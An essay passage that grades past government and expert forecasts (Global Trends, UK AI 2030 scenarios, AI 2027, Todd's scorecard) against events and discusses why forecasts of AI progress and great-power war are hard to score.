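Suppose Westland's officials wrote four scenarios about the strait in 2020. The scenarios differ in who governs Norland and how fast Sudland's navy grows, but all four assume that the two countries keep trading. If Sudland's navy is twice as large in 2026 as in any scenario, the outcome is outside the range the scenarios covered. If trade stops, an assumption behind all four was wrong. If the worst crisis of the decade is an epidemic, the officials focused on the wrong uncertainties.

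A set of scenarios can pass the range check too easily, because a range from lasting peace to nuclear war covers almost everything. A scenario also isn't mistaken just because its events never happen, since most of the events in a set of five quite different scenarios can't come true.

### Looking back at Global Trends

Gregory Treverton, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in 2015, compared the world that year with the edition of *Global Trends* that had looked ahead to it. He thought his predecessors had done "pretty well" but had relied too much on straight-line projection. He had nearly made the same mistake in his own book on intelligence, which he finished before September 2001. The book was optimistic about globalisation until he added a last chapter on what could go wrong. The two events he chose, a major terrorist attack on the United States and a global recession, both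 happened.

The council's edition on 2015 was weaker on terrorism. It mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor a possible attack on American soil (The Washington Times, 2012). *Retour sur le document de prospective américain Global Trends 2015* (François and Leprince, 2017), a French military review, notes that the edition did expect terrorists to make more use of international computer, financial and transport networks, but concludes that it underestimated the threat.

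The same edition did much better on China. Pavgi (2014), in *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, credits it with predicting that China's armed forces would challenge American power in Asia, and with warning of a possible war over Taiwan. It left open whether cyber warfare would "ever evolve into a decisive combat arm", which is still a fair question. Scenarios of AI and war depend on combining technological change with geopolitical trends, which David Gordon, one of the edition's main authors, told Pavgi was among the hardest parts of the work.

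The council made a similar mistake in 1997, when it expected precision weapons to make conflicts smaller and less costly by 2010, according to the Atlantic Council, which counts this among the edition's failures. The weapons did become more precise, but the council was wrong about their effect on war. It also predicted in 1997 that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, according to The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012). This came true because the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, so it is weak evidence of skill unless the council had expected something similar.

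Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) checked the 2004 edition. The council had foreseen growing antagonism between the United States and China. It had also imagined a new caliphate, but one founded by a moderate young preacher rather than a terrorist group like Islamic State. Defense One counts a clash over Taiwan among the council's errors, which seems unfair because the clash was only a scenario. A better example is Russia, which annexed Crimea ten years after the council wrote that the prospect of Moscow reasserting control over former Soviet states "seems improbable".

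The National Intelligence Council commissioned academics to review the first four editions of *Global Trends*, and its *Track Record of Global Trends Works* summarises their findings. The reviewers thought the council had correctly foreseen China's rise and Russia's decline, but China's power had "consistently increased faster than expected". They also wanted more attention to sudden crises and to how other countries would respond if American power declined. The Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*, a review of the next edition, noted that the full study wasn't available, so readers had to rely on the council's account of its own faults.

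According to *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), James Wirtz and Roger George later found several analytical biases in the edition on 2025. They also complained that scholars and intelligence officers had spent little time studying why such work succeeds or fails.

The error about speed could delay a preventive war without removing the risk of one. If Sudland underestimates how fast Norland is pulling ahead, it may wait at first, then decide to attack when it learns the truth.

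*Global Trends 2040* covers many years still to come, but its treatment of AI already looks too thin, because AI is prominent in almost every discussion of rivalry between the United States and China in 2026. Its three main questions are broad enough to include AI under what states prioritise, but none of its scenarios is about AI. Treverton instead faulted the 2021 edition for not including unlikely but important "wild cards", such as the use of a nuclear weapon in South Asia or eastern Europe.

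A good scenario can also fail to help anyone. Treverton writes that an early edition described something very close to the Covid-19 pandemic as a possibility, yet the pandemic "came as a surprise."

### Autonomous weapons and the 2025 target

In its 2021 paper on the future of the battlefield, the National Intelligence Council thought it possible that "truly autonomous" lethal weapons would choose and attack their own targets by 2040. This forecast can hardly turn out to be false, because the council would be right if the weapons appeared in 2022 and could still maintain that they had been possible if they never appeared.

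The date suggests that the council expected slow progress. Armies in Ukraine already use autonomous weapons alongside remotely operated ones, 14 years before 2040. Weapons with considerable autonomy clearly arrived early, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they are "truly autonomous". Armies have good reason to hide the details that would settle the question, and the wreckage of a drone that waited for a person to approve its attack may look just like the wreckage of one that didn't.

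The paper's judgement about weaker countries is easier to support. The council expected cheap automated systems to let these countries achieve effects that once only great powers could, and thought they might innovate more because they had less to lose. Ukraine's use of cheap drones against a much larger army fits this well.

NSCAI wanted the American armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. This was a target, not a forecast, so missing it would not mean the commission had predicted wrongly. By early 2026, AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts, but this does not show general readiness, because an army with excellent targeting software could still lack trained staff, reliable data and a way to update the software during a war. The commission's forecast that China could take the lead in AI within a decade is also unresolved, with the United States still ahead at the halfway point.

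### Britain's 2023 assumptions

The Government Office for Science's first set of scenarios for AI by 2030 ranged from a slowdown in progress ("AI Disappoints") to a system that can work on one task for weeks ("Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge").

Progress so far has been much closer to the second story. In its revision, the Government Office for Science cites METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a success rate of about 50%. This length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The Office also saw early signs that AI might soon manage tasks lasting weeks, which would be years ahead of the most advanced system in its 2023 stories. The comparison is only approximate, because METR measures how long a task would take a person and the tasks are all in software.

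Investors haven't turned away from AI either, contrary to the AI Disappoints scenario. The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users grew from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025.

The Office now states that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", and expects companies to find new uses for existing systems even if research slows. It evidently thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even Slow Burn, the mildest of the new scenarios, includes AI that is substantially better than in 2026. The change is reasonable, but it leaves planners without a scenario in which AI stalls almost completely, for example because a war destroys the main chip factories in 2027.

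The 2023 scenarios also included turning points in 2025. In AI Wild West, authoritarian countries begin selling cheap and capable AI products abroad that year. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 was quite similar, although the scenario described narrower products. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025, which didn't happen. One hit and one miss are unsurprising, since the Office designed the scenarios to differ.

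The Office reviewed its critical uncertainties in 2026 and decided that they still captured the main questions. It was judging its own work, but the decision seems fair, because capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics have all mattered since 2023. However, the uncertainties are so broad that it is hard to think of an important event in AI that none of them would cover.

### Who underestimated AI

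Forecasters outside government also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months.

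Todd also scored his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most but often far too low.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
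| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

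Todd explains some of these errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread the tests. On many of them, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so a forecast that adds a few points a year will be much too low.

The forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, and there haven't been any. This fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues that institutions slow the effects of AI, even when the technology advances quickly.

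Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a shorter period, with less dramatic results. The median survey respondent predicted a FrontierMath score of 40 percent for 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The survey's forecasts were 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. The Cybench error could be bad luck in a small set of results, but it matters most for conflict because cyberattacks are probably the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into a weapon.

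### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to be graded. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was happening at about 65 percent of the speed in their scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July after more data arrived. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

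The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied widely. It predicted a score of 85 percent on a test of repairing software by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, according to Todd, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario.

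The story begins in April 2025, and a superhuman AI researcher arrives 28 months later. At 90 percent of the story's speed, it would arrive after about 31 months, in November 2027, and at 70 percent, after 40 months, in August 2028.

The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, but it published each prediction and result in a spreadsheet that others can check. A separate project, described in *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, gives every prediction its own page with evidence for and against. AI agents collect the evidence, and the project's author approves each change. The tracker is only partly independent, because it uses the team's grades as one of its reference points.

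### Forecasting a war is different

According to Todd, Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". This is a good reason to listen to Schmidt about the speed of AI, but it isn't evidence for the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. Whether it can depends on how frightened governments behave.

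Superforecasters have done well on geopolitical questions but underestimated AI, so skill in one field may not carry over to the other. There is no obvious reason why people who are good at forecasting AI should be better than others at forecasting wars.

The technological predictions in *AI 2027* have held up much better than the political ones, though few of the political ones are due yet. In the scenario, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, but there was no sign in August that China had merged its companies' projects. If events move at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, this step would be due between about September 2026 and January 2027, so it may only be late. But China's leaders could also decide never to take it, however fast AI improves.

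Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that the American government would start a formal project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* finds growing involvement by national security officials but no such project. It leaves that prediction open, along with the essay's forecast of a decisive advantage in the 2030s, which can't be judged yet.

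Experts have often been wrong about wars that did not involve AI. *Times We Do Not Choose*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, notes that after the Cold War many scholars and official documents treated major wars as largely obsolete. Forecasts that look only a few months ahead can also be wrong. According to War on the Rocks, American officials failed to anticipate Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its intervention in Syria in 2015, despite repeated signals from Moscow.

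*Limits of Prediction*, on the CIA's website, reports that human predictions are on average not much better than chance or simple actuarial models. For war, such a model might divide the number of great-power wars in the past two centuries by the number of years. This rate is a useful starting point, but it doesn't show how much AI changes the risk.

Forecasts of rivalry are easier to get right than forecasts of war. *Major Findings on Great Power Competition at Mid-Decade*, published by the US National Defense University's press, reviews the university's 2020 findings on competition between great powers and concludes that most held up well. One was that the United States and China faced a long worldwide competition. That judgement was sound, but it would have been just as sound if the two countries had fought a war in 2024.

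Forecasts of great-power war are hard to score mainly because great powers rarely fight each other. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of such a war at 0.5 percent a year and another puts it at 2 percent. If the annual chances are independent, the chance of 20 peaceful years is 90 percent under the first forecast (0.995^20) and 67 percent under the second (0.98^20). After 20 peaceful years, someone who began with equal trust in both should give only a 58 percent chance that the first is right. Raising that to 95 percent would take about 194 years of peace in total. By comparison, Todd could find large errors in AI forecasts after 18 months.

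Forecasters could practise on smaller, more frequent events, such as collisions at sea, new export controls or the theft of AI models. Their results would show who understands the early stages of a crisis. They would be weaker evidence of who understands the last step, when a president who has tolerated several incidents decides whether to tolerate another.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well this skill carries over to other kinds. Planners would need one of those other kinds, the conditional forecast, to estimate how much more likely a Chinese attack would become if the United States gained a two-year lead in AI. Nobody can score such a forecast if the lead never appears, and if it appears and China doesn't attack, forecasts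 of 1 percent and 10 percent will both look reasonable.
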